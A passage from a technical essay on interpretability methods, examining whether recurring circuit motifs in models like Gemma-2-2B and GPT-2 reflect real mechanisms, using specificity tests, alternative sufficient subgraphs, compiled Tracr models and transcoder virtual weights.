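| Specificity gap, Gemma-2-2B (% of normal accuracy) | −0.2 | 29.7 | 28.3 |

The coarse circuits recur because they consist mostly of the same MLP blocks, which every task needs. In Llama-3.2-3B, 14 of the 17 components shared by all six circuits were MLP blocks. The neuron and feature circuits are specific to their tasks, but most of their parts change from prompt to prompt. The feature results are the most relevant to attribution graphs, although they come from one model and from autoencoders rather than transcoders.

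A search for frequent features can return ones that the model doesn't need to answer correctly. On indirect object identification in Gemma-2-2B, 256 features recurred in at least half of the prompts, and ablating all of them left accuracy at 100%. Ablating each prompt's own top 10% of features instead lowered the log-probability of the right name by 12 to 20 nats, which divides its probability by at least 160,000. Li and Subramani conclude that the recurring features encode the template, while the features that select the name differ between prompts. The comparison between the two ablations is uneven, because the second removed roughly 4 to 12 times as many features.

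The results for addition are more encouraging because the recurring features also matter to the model's performance. They made up 41% of each prompt's circuit, compared with 4% for neurons, and ablating them removed all of the model's accuracy on addition.

A motif with low specificity can still be a mechanism because, as Li and Subramani point out, models may reuse general operations for many tasks. For example, ablating a motif that looks up facts about places should harm several related tasks, so the researcher has to say beforehand which ones.

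### New wordings

Li and Subramani's test prompts came from the same tasks and formats as the prompts that produced the circuits, so a pattern tied to a particular wording could still pass. Holding out whole templates is a stricter test. A hundred prompts that differ only in the name of the city give little more evidence about wording than a single prompt would. Ten prompts from each of ten templates would be much more informative.

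Transfer tests by Rai and colleagues suggest that many circuits would fail. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* cites evidence that circuits depend on token position and that methods that ignore position recover them poorly. The rule for finding a motif on a new prompt therefore has to specify where to intervene, for example at the last token of the city's name.

If the "region" features were active on a new wording but suppressing them had no effect, the motif probably isn't the mechanism for that prompt. If no "region" feature was active, the test may have failed because the dictionary uses a different feature for the same concept, so the failure is only weak evidence about the model.

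### Several circuits for one task

Tests like these usually assume that there is one circuit to find. Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, challenge that assumption. They look for *sheaves*, which are subgraphs that can perform a task by themselves when every other edge is set to zero. Their program learns which edges of GPT-2 to keep by minimising

*L* = *L*<sub>fidelity</sub> + λ<sub>*s*</sub>*L*<sub>sparsity</sub> + λ<sub>*c*</sub>*L*<sub>complete</sub> + λ<sub>*o*</sub>*L*<sub>overlap</sub>

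The first term rewards right answers, and the second penalises extra edges. The third requires the model to fail without the chosen edges. The last term, which is new, penalises edges that an earlier run already selected.

Two subgraphs, with 1,158 and 1,289 edges out of about 32,500, each gave the right answer every time on indirect object identification. Removing either one left the model at about 46% accuracy, close to guessing between the two names. The subgraphs had 96 edges in common, a Jaccard similarity of 4.1%, while two random sets of these sizes would share about 46 edges. On eight other benchmarks, the similarity was between 5% and 11%.

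Across 20 runs, 7,382 edges appeared in at least one subgraph, but only 11 appeared in every one. These results seem to show a small core surrounded by edges that vary a great deal, although Chen and colleagues take them as evidence against a common core. Random subgraphs of this size would have practically no chance of sharing even one edge across 20 runs, and these runs were penalised for overlapping. The 11 edges alone also achieved over 90% accuracy.

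Chen and colleagues then reduced the core to a chain of three edges, from the input through the first MLP block and head 7 in layer 10 to the output. This chain was right 86.7% of the time. In the full model, cutting any one of the three edges left accuracy above 99%, while cutting any two reduced it to about 31%. This is odd because cutting one edge should break a chain as completely as cutting two.

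The chain may not reflect how the full model works. It gives the head information about what each token is but not about where to attend, so the head probably attends about equally to every token. Earlier work on GPT-2 found that this head lowers the scores of names it attends to. The giver's name appears twice in the prompt and the recipient's once, so the giver's score would fall further, leaving the recipient's higher. If so, the chain solves the task by counting how often each name appears.

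When Chen and colleagues excluded the three edges, they could no longer find an accurate subgraph for the whole task. They did find one for ABBA prompts and another for BABA prompts, and concluded that no edge is indispensable. But splitting the prompts this way makes the task easier. The right answer is always the first name in ABBA prompts and always the second in BABA prompts, so a subgraph could produce the right name from position alone.

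The similarity between circuits also depends on how strictly they have to match the model. With another method, Edge Pruning, the lowest similarity between two circuits was 0.064 when they only had to favour the right name, and 0.34 when they had to match the model's probabilities for every possible next token. Part of the disagreement between circuits thus comes from using an easy test that many subgraphs can pass.

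Chen and colleagues also give a theoretical reason to expect many such subgraphs. If each edge adds a small amount to the score of the right answer, very different sets of edges can have nearly the same total, and the answer stays the same as long as that total is high enough. A hundred edges contain about 17 trillion sets of ten. The argument shows that many sufficient subgraphs exist, but not that the model uses each one as a separate mechanism. They could all be pieces of one widely distributed computation, which is close to the view Chen and colleagues favour.

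A mechanism may be present even when its motif is missing, because different subgraphs can explain the same behavior. The search may have kept one route to the answer on the Dallas prompt and a different, equally good route on the Oakland prompt. This is less of a problem for attribution graphs than for learned subgraphs, because the model, the dictionary and the prompt together determine the full graph. Alternative routes are lost mostly during pruning, so the researcher can look for a missing motif in the unpruned graph before concluding that the mechanism is absent.

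A motif can also recur because of the method used to find it. When Li and Subramani used two attribution methods, EAP-IG and RelP, on the same task, the resulting circuits of heads and MLP blocks had a Jaccard similarity of only 0.23. EAP-IG's circuits for two different tasks had a similarity of 0.56, so the choice of method affected these circuits more than the choice of task did. If a motif appears everywhere, the researcher should check that it also appears with another way of ranking nodes and edges.

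### Planting a known pattern

A more direct way to expose such habits is to run the search on a model whose algorithm is known. Chen and colleagues mention *Tracr*, a compiler that turns a short human-written program into transformer weights. A researcher could write several programs that share a subroutine, such as looking up one item and using the result to look up another. They could then compile the programs, train transcoders, build and prune the graphs, and check whether the search finds the subroutine.

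Programs with no shared subroutine would be just as useful, because any motif the search found in them would be a false alarm unless the transformer's architecture produced it. Adding a pattern directly to random graphs, as Bloem did, is easier but tests only the search, whereas a compiled model also tests the dictionary, pruning and node matching. Nobody appears to have used compiled models to validate a motif search on attribution graphs.

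Chen and colleagues object that these benchmarks assume a single correct circuit. This assumption is less of a problem for a compiled model, because the programmer knows which steps the weights carry out, but a trained model may well reach the same output by several routes. Compiled models are also tidier than trained ones, typically giving each variable its own direction in the residual stream. A search that fails on compiled models is therefore unlikely to work on Gemma, but one that succeeds on them might still fail on Gemma.

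### Checking the weights

The transcoder's weights offer another check, which needs no new graphs. For two features at the same token position, the connection through the residual stream is the same on every prompt, apart from a positive scaling factor. This is their *virtual weight*. In a cross-layer transcoder, it is

*V*(*s*→*t*) = Σ<sub>ℓ</sub> **d**<sub>*s*</sub><sup>ℓ</sup> · **e**<sub>*t*</sub>

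where **d**<sub>*s*</sub><sup>ℓ</sup> is the vector that the source writes at layer ℓ, **e**<sub>*t*</sub> is the direction that the target reads, and the sum covers the layers from the source up to the one before the target. Between positions, the connection also depends on where the attention heads attend, so it varies with the prompt.

The interference that Ameisen and colleagues found makes this difficult. Gemma-2-2B's residual stream has 2,304 dimensions, and two random unit vectors in that space typically have a dot product of about 0.02 in magnitude. If a target has a real connection of 0.08 to one feature and random connections to a million others, about 60 of the random connections will be larger than the real one.

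One version of Ameisen and colleagues' correction, which uses co-activation, is

*V*<sub>corrected</sub>(*s*→*t*) = *V*(*s*→*t*) · E[*a*<sub>*s*</sub>*a*<sub>*t*</sub>] / E[*a*<sub>*t*</sub>]

where *a*<sub>*s*</sub> and *a*<sub>*t*</sub> are the two activations and E is the average over a large body of text. If two features are never active together, their corrected weight is zero, however large the original.

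Agreement between a motif's edges and these virtual weights is limited evidence that the motif is a mechanism. Within one position, an edge is the virtual weight multiplied by positive numbers, so the two always have the same sign. Both also come from the same dictionary, so its faults affect both.

The weights are more useful for predicting new cases. If the motif was found on prompts about 25 states, the weights for the other 25 should be larger for matching pairs, such as "Ohio" → "say Columbus", than for mismatched ones, such as "Ohio" → "say Austin". Interference affects both groups equally, so it should average out. The uncorrected weights are better for this comparison because the correction would favour "Ohio" and "Columbus" merely because they appear in the same texts.
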